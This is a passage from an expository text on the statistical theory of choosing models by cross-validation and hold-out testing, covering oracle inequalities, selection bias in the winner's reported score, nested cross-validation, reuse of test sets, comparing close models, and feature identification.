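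e ≤ √(2e·ln(M/δ)/(0.8m)) + 2·ln(M/δ)/(3m).

For 100 candidates and 200 test examples, this gives e ≤ 0.141, about half the earlier limit. With 20,000 test examples, the limit is 0.0014, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.028.

Tsybakov's noise condition covers the cases in between. It requires that a classifier with excess risk e disagree with the best possible one on at most a fraction of inputs of order e^(1/γ), for some γ ≥ 1. The remainder in the oracle inequality is then of order m^(−γ/(2γ−1)), apart from a factor of ln M, which gives 1/m for γ = 1 and approaches 1/√m as γ grows. If f° is not among the candidates, the inequality with this faster rate only bounds the selected candidate's excess risk over f° by C times the lowest excess among the candidates, plus the remainder, for some constant C > 1.

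Squared error needs no noise condition. Dudoit and van der Laan show that if responses and predictions lie between −½ and ½, the difference between a model's loss and the best possible predictor's loss has variance at most four times the model's excess risk.

### Selection by k-fold cross-validation

In k-fold cross-validation the candidates are learners, each with k fold models, and the winner is the learner with the lowest average error. The convexity bound holds for each learner, so a union bound gives t = √(k·ln(2M/δ)/(2n)). For ten folds and 100 learners, t is 0.204, and by the same argument as before, the average risk of the winner's fold models is within 0.41 of the lowest such average. With five folds, t is 0.144 and the average risk is within 0.29 of the lowest. This method gives no guarantee for leave-one-out, where k = n.

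Dudoit and van der Laan prove oracle inequalities of this kind for the expected excess risk. They compare the chosen learner with the one whose models have the lowest average risk when trained on the reduced samples. For any bounded loss, the remainder is of order ln M/√m, where M is the number of learners and m is the number of examples in each test set. With n = 1,000 and ten folds, each reduced sample contains 900 examples, and for 100 learners and losses between 0 and 1 their formula gives a remainder of about 0.75. The convexity argument gives 0.30 for the same quantity because it uses a variance of ¼, the largest possible for such losses, where their proof allows 1.

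For squared error, the remainder is of order (ln M)/m, but the oracle's excess risk is multiplied by 1 + 2a, for any chosen a > 0. A smaller a makes the remainder larger. In the same setting, with n = 1,000 and responses and predictions between −½ and ½, the remainder is above 4 for every a. Squared error cannot exceed 1 in this range, so the bound is uninformative despite its faster rate.

van der Vaart, Dudoit and van der Laan (2006), in *Oracle Inequalities for Multi-fold Cross Validation*, extend these results to some unbounded losses and to classification under Tsybakov's condition, with the same benchmark. Their proof treats each split as a separate hold-out test and then averages over splits, so it shows no benefit from using more than one. The constants are again large. In the example where the more probable label has probability at least 0.9, the remainder for 100 learners falls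 below 1 only when each test set has more than about 1,150 examples.

These inequalities are more useful for showing how many candidates one can compare as n grows. Van der Vaart and colleagues select among up to n² regression estimators, each designed for a different degree of smoothness of the target function. With a small added penalty, cross-validation achieves the best possible rate for every degree of smoothness, up to a constant factor, even when the true degree is unknown. But the logarithm of M can be large. Choosing among all subsets of 100 features means comparing 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and the simple hold-out margin with 200 test examples is then 0.43. The bounds do not account for how similar many of these candidates are.

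An oracle inequality also does not guarantee that the best learner will be selected, which requires a test set large enough to detect the difference between the learners. Lei shows that if the worse learner's excess risk shrinks like n^(−α) with α < 1, the probability of choosing the better learner tends to 1 when the test set grows faster than n^α, as it does with any fixed number of folds. At α = 1, the usual rate for models with a fixed number of parameters, the test set would have to become much larger than the training set. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation cannot achieve this, but a reversed version that trains on one fold and tests on all the others can.

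### Choosing a class of models

*Distribution-free Deviation Bounds of Learning via Model Selection with Cross-validation Risk Estimation* applies VC theory to the choice between classes of models. Cross-validation estimates the lowest risk in each class by training an empirical risk minimiser (ERM) on one part of the data and testing it on another. The procedure selects the class with the lowest estimate, or the simplest such class if several tie, and then trains an ERM from that class on an independent sample.

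The final model's excess risk over the best model in any class is the gap between the best model in the selected class and the best overall, plus the gap between the trained model and the best in its class. The first gap is zero if every estimate is off by less than half the difference in risk between the best class and the next best. That difference depends on the unknown distribution, so no sample size guarantees the right class for every distribution.

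The benefit comes from the second part. By the VC bound quoted earlier, an ERM trained on 500 examples within a class of VC dimension 1 has risk at most 0.65 above the lowest in the class. For an ERM trained on all 1,000 examples within a class of dimension 50, the bound is 1.96, which guarantees nothing. According to the paper, such pessimistic bounds may have no practical use. A revised version, *Distribution-free Deviation Bounds and The Role of Domain Knowledge in Learning* (2023), adds simulations in which the candidate classes fit the problem to varying degrees.

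### Aggregated hold-out

Cross-validation averages the error estimates and then selects once. Aggregated hold-out, which Maillard and colleagues analyse, selects first and averages afterwards:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a test part.
2. Train every candidate on the training part and keep the model with the lowest test error.
3. Repeat for several splits.
4. Average the predictions of the models kept.

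For a convex loss, the averaged predictor's risk is at most the average risk of the models selected on each split, so any oracle inequality for the expected risk of hold-out also applies to the averaged predictor. The same argument bounds the risk itself with high probability. For any number of splits, with 100 candidates, 200 test examples per split and losses between 0 and 1, the averaged predictor's risk is at most the average of the selected models' test errors plus 0.138, with probability at least 95%.

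For classification, a majority vote of the models kept replaces the average of their predictions, and the vote's excess risk is at most twice their average excess risk. In Maillard and colleagues' oracle inequality for the vote, the bound is 3 times the lowest excess risk plus a remainder that adapts to Tsybakov's condition. With 200 test examples and 100 candidates, that remainder is still about 1 even when the more probable label always has probability at least 0.9.

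Aggregated hold-out does much better in simulations than these bounds suggest. Maillard and colleagues used 500 examples to choose the penalty for a kernel regression method. On a smooth target with one feature, aggregated hold-out with ten splits roughly matched cross-validation. On a discontinuous target with two features, it was clearly better than cross-validation, and at its best it was as accurate as the best single candidate trained on all the data. Selecting a single candidate cannot beat that accuracy, but averaging several can, because the average need not be one of the candidates.

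They also chose the number of neighbours for a nearest-neighbour classifier. Voting was more accurate than cross-validation with ten or more splits, and less accurate with two. Running cross-validation inside bootstrap samples and then voting was far less accurate than either. Copies of the same example ended up in both the training and test folds. This made the single-nearest-neighbour rule look better than it was, so cross-validation often selected it.

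### Retraining the winner on all the data

After k-fold cross-validation, people usually retrain the winning learner on all the data. None of the guarantees above covers the retrained model. Dudoit and van der Laan prove a large-sample result with the best full-sample model as the benchmark, but they still compare the winner's fold models with that benchmark, not the retrained model. Maillard and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping only models that they have tested.

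A guarantee for the selected model still needs a limit on how much worse the full-sample model can be than the fold models, and this limit must hold for every candidate at once. No such limit holds for arbitrary learners, and ten-fold cross-validation may even select a learner that does well when trained on 900 examples but fails when trained on 1,000. Even if each learner improves on average with more data, the guarantee can fail, because the selection uses the same sample and may favour a learner on the samples where retraining makes it worse.

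The missing guarantee would follow if every candidate were uniformly stable, because the bounds for uniformly stable learners cover the model trained on the full sample, and a union bound extends them to the selected candidate. The last two rows of the table assume a stability parameter of 1/n, where n is the size of the training set.

| Scheme, n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 | t for one learner | t for the winner of 100 | Risk covered |
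|---|---|---|---|
| Hold-out, 200 tested | 0.096 | 0.144 | winner trained on 800 |
| Ten-fold, any learners | 0.136 | 0.204 | average over the winner's fold models |
| Ten-fold, uniformly stable learners | 0.23 | 0.30 | retrained winner |
| Leave-one-out, uniformly stable learners | 0.130 | 0.194 | retrained winner |

Doubling t gives an oracle inequality. For leave-one-out, it puts the risk of the selected model, after retraining on the full sample, within 0.39 of the lowest risk among the 100 full-sample models. The assumption behind this bound is often unrealistic when the candidates differ in how strongly they penalise complexity. For ridge regression with 100 penalties, t is 0.58 for leave-one-out even if every penalty is at least 1. In practice people also try much smaller penalties, for which the bound gives no useful guarantee.

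Stability on average is too weak to give a useful bound for a long list of candidates. With hypothesis stability of 1/n, Lei's bound and Chebyshev's inequality gave t = 0.37 for one learner. Under a union bound over M learners, t grows like √M instead of √(ln M), reaching 0.53 for two learners and 3.7 for 100.

Unlabelled data make it possible to bound the winner's risk without assuming stability. Bax and Kooti's check measures how often the classifier trained on the full sample disagrees with its fold models on these data. Only the winner needs this check, so the number of candidates affects only the cross-validation margin. With 100 candidates, 10,000 new unlabelled inputs and a disagreement rate of 3%, the retrained winner's risk is at most its ten-fold estimate plus 0.25. For a single learner, the added term is 0.18.

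*Stability Regularized Cross-Validation* selects a model using its measured instability as well as its k-fold error. Its bound covers every candidate in a finite list fixed in advance, and among candidates with equal k-fold error, the bound is lowest for the most stable one. The theoretical weight on instability may be too conservative, so the method compares different weights on held-out data.

For some estimators, one can analyse the effect of the smaller training sets directly. *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation* (Arlot and Lerasle, 2016) proves a finite-sample oracle inequality for k-fold cross-validation and for a version that corrects the bias caused by the smaller training sets. The result applies only to estimating a probability density under squared error.

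## Where choosing models by resampled error goes beyond the guarantees

The union bound covers a winner picked from a list that was complete before the test, but with a wider margin. In practice, people often report the winner's error without that margin, add candidates after seeing earlier scores, or treat a win as proof that one model is better than another, or even that the model is true.

### Reporting the winner's own score

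The 100 classifiers from the last section each copy a coin-flip feature, so all have risk 0.5. Their lowest error rate on 200 test examples averages about 41%. Testing on all 1,000 examples, as ten-fold cross-validation does, raises that average only to about 46%. The chance that the selected classifier looks better than it is grows quickly with the number of candidates. If ten independent estimates of the same risk are each equally likely to be too high or too low, the lowest is too low with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

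Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this selection bias for learners that biologists used on gene-expression data. They simulated at least 1,000 data sets, each with 20 examples in each of two classes and 6,000 features unrelated to the class. For each data set they tuned a classifier by cross-validation, retrained it with the best-scoring setting on all 40 examples and tested it on 20,000 new ones. One classifier, shrunken centroids, pulls the two class averages towards the overall average, then assigns an example to the class with the nearer average. Its true error was 50%, but the ten-fold estimate for the best-scoring setting averaged 37.8%. For a support vector machine tuned by leave-one-out, the corresponding estimate averaged 41.7%. With either classifier, the estimate was more than 20 points too low on over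 a fifth of the data sets.

The best of ten independent useless classifiers tested on 40 examples would show a gap of about 12 points. The bias is usually smaller with more data and a real signal. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared two procedures on 13 benchmark data sets, using kernel ridge regression with only two settings to tune. One procedure tuned the settings once on all the data and kept them fixed during ten-fold cross-validation, while the other repeated the tuning inside every fold. The first gave a lower error estimate on all 13 data sets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points.

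A bias of one point can still matter when comparing learners. The bias was largest on a breast cancer data set, where three different learners evaluated without it were only 0.2 points apart.

Selection can also make the chosen model itself worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a kernel with one width for all features to a more flexible kernel with a separate width for each. The flexible kernel includes the simple one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could not do worse. When tuned by leave-one-out squared error, it reached a lower leave-one-out score on 11 of the 13 data sets but had a higher test error on ten. On heart-disease data with 13 features and 170 training examples, the leave-one-out score fell from 42.6 to 37.0 while the test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. The search had so many widths to adjust that it fitted the noise in the leave-one-out score.

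### Repeating the tuning inside the resampling

Nested cross-validation remedies a biased score by treating tuning as part of the learner and repeating it in every fold. Each outer fold tests a selected model that was tuned and trained only on the other folds. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, this procedure is the same as Stone's assessment of a cross-validated choice. Bates and colleagues' interval method has the same name but a different purpose.

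The bound for any learner also applies to the tuned learner. With ten outer folds and n = 1,000, the nested estimate is within 0.136 of the average risk of the ten tuned models with probability at least 95%, however many candidates each tuning run compared. The union bound for the winner of 100 gave 0.204. However, the nested bound covers models tuned and trained on 900 examples, and tuning may select a different candidate in each outer fold. The bound extends to the model finally tuned on all 1,000 examples only if the tuned learner is stable, and near-ties between candidates can make it unstable.

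In Varma and Simon's simulations, the nested estimate averaged 54.2% for shrunken centroids on data with no informative features, where the true error is 50%. For a support vector machine on data with ten informative features, it averaged 35.3% against a true error of 32.0%. They attribute both differences to training on 39 examples instead of 40. The smaller training set can't explain the first difference, because without informative features the risk is 50% at every sample size. The cause must be that the design fixed the classes at 20 each, so leaving out an example always puts its class in the minority of the training set, as in the tied samples that mislead the majority classifier.

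Other simulations support the remedy. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* found that, on pure noise, nested cross-validation gave chance-level estimates at every sample size and only methods that pooled training and test data were too optimistic. *Improving the Robustness of Variable Selection and Predictive Performance* found that the tuning run overstated the AUC most when the signal was weak or the sample small, and that an outer five-fold loop reduced the bias.

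The cost is computation. With 100 candidates and ten folds in both loops, the nested estimate takes 10,010 training runs, whereas the tuning itself takes 1,000. In 2018 Tsamardinos and colleagues proposed a bootstrap correction that needs no further training:

1. Cross-validate every candidate once, and store the losses in a table with one row per example and one column per candidate.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample of rows and find the candidate with the lowest average loss on it.
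3. Average that candidate's losses over the rows left out.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

The left-out examples have no influence on the choice among the 100 useless classifiers, so the corrected estimate averages 50%. The estimate tends to be slightly too high when candidates really differ, because each choice uses only about 632 distinct examples. The out-of-bag bound does not apply to learners that train on the data, because the choice among them depends on losses from fold models, which may have trained on the left-out examples.

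### Searching with the same test set

Nested cross-validation works if a program can repeat the whole search. Often, though, a person directs the search and uses each score to decide what to try next. Because these choices depend on the scores, a union bound over only the models tried fails.

Suppose someone tests 101 of the coin-flip features on the 200 test examples, reverses each one that is wrong more than half the time, and takes a majority vote of all 101. Each feature now agrees with the test labels slightly more often than chance, by 2.8 percentage points on average. Combining these small advantages gives the vote a test error of about 29%, although its risk is still 50%. The union bound for 102 classifiers fixed in advance gives a margin of 0.144, but the vote's test error is 0.21 below its risk. With 1,001 features, the vote's test error would be about 4%.

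The bound fails because the vote was not on any list before the test. Depending on the scores, it could have been any of 2¹⁰¹ different votes. A union bound over all of them is valid, but the margin is 0.43. The same counting works for any model that one can describe in b bits without using the test data:

t = √((b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ))/(2m)).

With 10,000 test examples, a 100-bit description of the model gives a bound of 0.06. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) traces this approach to Arora and Zhang, who in 2021 imagined describing the model to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set.

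Dwork and colleagues (2015) used another approach in *The Reusable Holdout*, which limits what each score reveals. The analyst can access the hold-out data only through their algorithm. For each model, the algorithm compares the average loss on the training data with that on the hold-out data. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the hold-out average with noise added, and deducts one from a budget of B such answers.

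In the voting example, most features have similar error rates on both sets, so the analyst sees mostly training scores and learns almost nothing about the hold-out labels. A vote built from those scores fits the noise in the training data. If the vote's training error is far enough below its hold-out error, the algorithm returns a value near 50%.

The guarantee rests on stability again. Because of the noise, replacing one hold-out example barely changes the distribution of the answers, and whatever the analyst builds from the answers is equally insensitive to that example. For M models chosen adaptively, all answers are within t of the true risks with probability at least 1 − δ until the budget runs out, provided the hold-out set has at least about

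C·√B·ln(M/δ)/t²

examples, where C is a constant and a further logarithmic factor is left out. Using a fresh hold-out set after each detected case of overfitting would need a number proportional to B instead of √B. The theorem does not specify C, so it gives no margin for 200 or 1,000 examples.

In practice, reusing test sets has done less harm than the voting example suggests. Researchers built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily reused image benchmarks, by repeating the original collection process. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the results. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, mostly because the new images differed slightly from the old ones, and the models kept their ranking. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a meta-analysis of machine learning competitions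 also found little substantial overfitting.

Fregonara and colleagues also trained 36,000 models in their own experiment. They used two image benchmarks and three language tasks, with eight architectures per benchmark and 30 runs per architecture. Each run drew a new split of the data and 30 random configurations, each including a random seed, and trained a model with each configuration. They then compared the model with the best validation score to the one with the best test score. Choosing on the test set inflated the reported accuracy on every benchmark, but often by little compared with the variation between data splits. In many cases both rules picked the same model. Tuning all architectures on the test set barely changed their ranking.

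The inflation cannot be negative, because both choices come from the same 30 models and one of them maximises the test score, so only its size is informative. The settings were drawn at random, not chosen in light of earlier scores, so the union bound covers this kind of search, and the experiment does not test adaptive search. Fregonara and colleagues cite a case of deliberate tuning, by Koleiev and colleagues in 2026, in which a single model tuned on the test data reached the top ranks of a drug-discovery leaderboard.

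The results may be mild partly because competing models make similar mistakes. If 100 classifiers each have a true error rate of 20%, the lowest error rate measured on 200 examples is on average 7.1 percentage points too low when their errors are independent, but 2.2 points too low when the measured error rates of any two classifiers have a correlation of 0.9.

### Calling one of two close models better

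Correlated errors help a comparison because most of the noise cancels in the difference. But the difference may then be so small that the remaining noise behaves quite differently from the noise in a single estimate.

The central limit theorem behind the usual cross-validation interval requires loss stability γ to shrink faster than σ²/n. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, express this condition as a ratio that must vanish, the relative loss stability:

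r = n·γ/σ².

Here n is the size of each training set. A comparison uses the difference between the two models' losses instead of the loss. For a single model on noisy data, σ² converges to a positive value, so a small γ is enough. If two models converge to the same predictions, σ² also goes to zero, so γ has to shrink even faster.

Bayle and colleagues prove that the comparison between two Lasso fits with slightly different penalties is not relatively stable, although each fit is on its own. This holds even when the data follow a linear model with independent Gaussian features and noise, provided at least one feature has a true coefficient of zero. In the comparison, σ² is at most of order 1/n² while γ is at least of order 1/n^2.5, so r grows at least like √n, and more data makes the problem worse.

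Soft-thresholding, a simpler relative of the Lasso, shows where this comes from. It moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/n and sets any that would cross zero to zero. Raising λ by 1 moves every coefficient that stays nonzero a further 1/n towards zero. If the true coefficient is large, this move has the same direction for practically every training set. If the true coefficient is zero, the direction depends on chance, because the sign of the estimate does. The sign is then in effect a majority vote among the training examples, and the folds become correlated in the same way as for the majority classifier on coin-flip labels.

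The main simulation by Bayle and colleagues used ten folds, four non-zero coefficients, six zero coefficients and a noise standard deviation of 10, with up to 100,000 examples. They plot the coverage without giving percentages, but one can calculate it from the limiting variances for soft-thresholding. A nominal 95% interval based on the true σ covers the difference in risk about 65% of the time. The usual estimate of σ from the test losses is too large here, which raises coverage to about 85%. Intervals for either model alone are accurate in the limit.

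The failure does not affect every comparison. In their simulations, comparisons of two ridge regressions were stable, and so were comparisons of two soft-thresholding fits when no true coefficient was zero. The failure also matters little in this design with 1,000 examples, because the two risks differ by thousandths while each is about 100.

Bayle and colleagues offer a safe alternative that needs only a 97.5% interval for each model. The interval for the difference runs from the first model's lower end minus the second's upper end to the first's upper end minus the second's lower end. In the limit, it contains the true difference at least 95% of the time, but it does not account for the noise that the two models share. In the soft-thresholding example with 1,000 examples, its half-width is about 20, compared with about 0.004 for the interval that fails.

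*Cross-Fitting Under Nonregularity* (Fava, 2026) keeps the narrow interval and corrects its variance. For two folds, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the errors of the two fold estimates. To estimate ρ, the method repeatedly trains one model on a random half of each fold. It then tests each model on both halves of the other fold, only one of which trained the other model, and takes the difference in error between the halves. If sharing data makes the two models' errors move together, the two differences tend to have the same sign, and their average product estimates ρ.

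Fava simulated data in which five features carried no information about the response, and compared a random forest and a neural network each with predicting the mean. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage of nominal 95% intervals across two noise distributions and sample sizes of 1,000 and 2,000, with 2,400 repetitions each.

| Compared with predicting the mean | Correlation ignored | Correlation estimated |
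|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 91.5–92.8% | 94.2–94.8% |
| Random forest | 85.5–90.4% | 94.5–95.8% |

The lowest figure, 85.5%, corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.8. The guarantee is asymptotic and requires that changing a training example mainly affect predictions near that example. This condition is plausible for forests but can fail for models in which every example affects predictions through the same few parameters, so the method does not resolve the Lasso case.

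An exact finite-sample test can compare two fixed classifiers on a separate test set. It uses only the examples on which they disagree, and in a two-class problem exactly one classifier is right on each. If their risks are equal, each classifier is equally likely to be right on such an example. With 12 disagreements, a split of 9–3 or more lopsided then occurs 15% of the time, and a split of 10–2 or more lopsided occurs 3.9% of the time.

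None of these tests helps if the two learners were tuned under different rules. Cawley and Talbot evaluated three learners on their 13 data sets, repeating the tuning in every split, and the average ranks were nearly equal, at 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. They then used a common shortcut for one learner, tuning it on only the first five splits and applying the median settings to every split. Its average rank improved to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, and this advantage was statistically significant but spurious.

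### Reading the winner as the true model

Scientists often want to know which features matter, and they take the features of the selected model as the answer. Arlot and Celisse call this aim identification and distinguish it from selecting a model to predict well. A procedure is consistent for identification if the probability that it picks the smallest correct model tends to 1. It is efficient for prediction if the chosen model's excess loss, divided by the lowest excess loss among the candidate models, tends to 1.

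Shao and Zhang showed separately in 1993 that leave-one-out and k-fold cross-validation can be inconsistent in linear regression, and Yang extended the result to more general settings in 2007. Lei explains that the best model and a slightly larger one both have estimation errors of order 1/√n, so a test on about n examples picks the wrong one with a probability that does not go to zero as n grows.

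A calculation for one extra feature makes this concrete. Suppose that the features are independent with variance 1, that the noise has variance v, and that we average over many random splits with n₁ training examples each. In one split, let b₁ be the feature's coefficient estimated from the training part and b₂ the one estimated from the test part. Including the feature changes the average squared test error by about b₁² − 2b₁b₂. Averaged over splits, this is

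−b̂² + (v/n)·(1 + n/n₁),

where b̂ is the estimate from all n examples. Cross-validation therefore includes the feature when n·b̂²/v exceeds 1 + n/n₁. For a useless feature, n·b̂²/v is the square of a standard normal variable at every sample size. With leave-one-out the threshold is 2, and the square exceeds it with probability 16%, whether n is a thousand or a million.

Training on fewer examples raises the threshold. The table shows the effect at n = 1,000, including for a real feature whose coefficient is a tenth of the noise standard deviation.

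| Training examples per split | Includes a given useless feature | Excludes all of six useless features | Includes the weak real feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 16% | 36% | 96% |
| 900 | 15% | 39% | 96% |
| 500 | 8% | 59% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99% | 44% |

Consistency therefore needs test sets much larger than the training sets, but at a given n, such splits also miss real but weak features. As Arlot and Celisse report, Yang proved more generally in 2005 that no selection procedure in regression can both be consistent and achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error.

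A model confidence set contains every candidate whose risk is not distinguishable from the lowest on the available data, and is designed to include the best candidate with a stated probability, such as 95%. Lei builds it from the cross-validated differences between candidates, because noise shared by the candidates cancels in them. Lei showed in 2020 that choosing the simplest model in such a set can be consistent for feature selection in linear regression, where ordinary k-fold cross-validation is not. The set is a more rigorous version of the common rule of thumb of choosing the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

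The coverage of these sets is again asymptotic, and because they compare close models, they depend on the differences being stable. The union bound gives a finite-sample version. For 100 candidates and 200 test examples, the set of all candidates whose test error is within 0.276 of the lowest contains the best candidate with probability at least 95%. If the lowest error is 20%, this set includes every candidate with a test error up to 47.6%.

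### Choosing only for prediction

Someone who wants only a good predictor can ignore many of these problems. With the 100 useless classifiers, the reported 41% is wrong, but choosing the winner does no harm because no other candidate is better. Including a useless feature in a regression does little harm either. When leave-one-out wrongly includes one in the example above, the risk rises by about 0.004v on average, while leaving out the weak real feature raises it by 0.01v. For prediction, the larger training sets that make cross-validation inconsistent are therefore the better choice.

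For this purpose, it remains defensible to choose among a moderate number of candidates by five- or ten-fold cross-validation, and to retrain the winner on all the data if the learners don't change erratically with sample size. The winner's score is best used for ranking, though *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* notes that it may be nearly unbiased when only a few stable models compete. Given Fregonara and colleagues' results, it is also reasonable to compare models that were all tuned on the same test set, though they ask researchers to disclose this.

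Tuning many settings on little data can hurt the predictor itself, as the heart-disease example showed. Cawley and Talbot found that the variance of the selection score matters at least as much as its bias, because noise leads the search to settings that score well on the sample by chance. They suggest tuning fewer settings, penalising extreme ones, stopping the search early, or averaging over several settings instead of choosing one.
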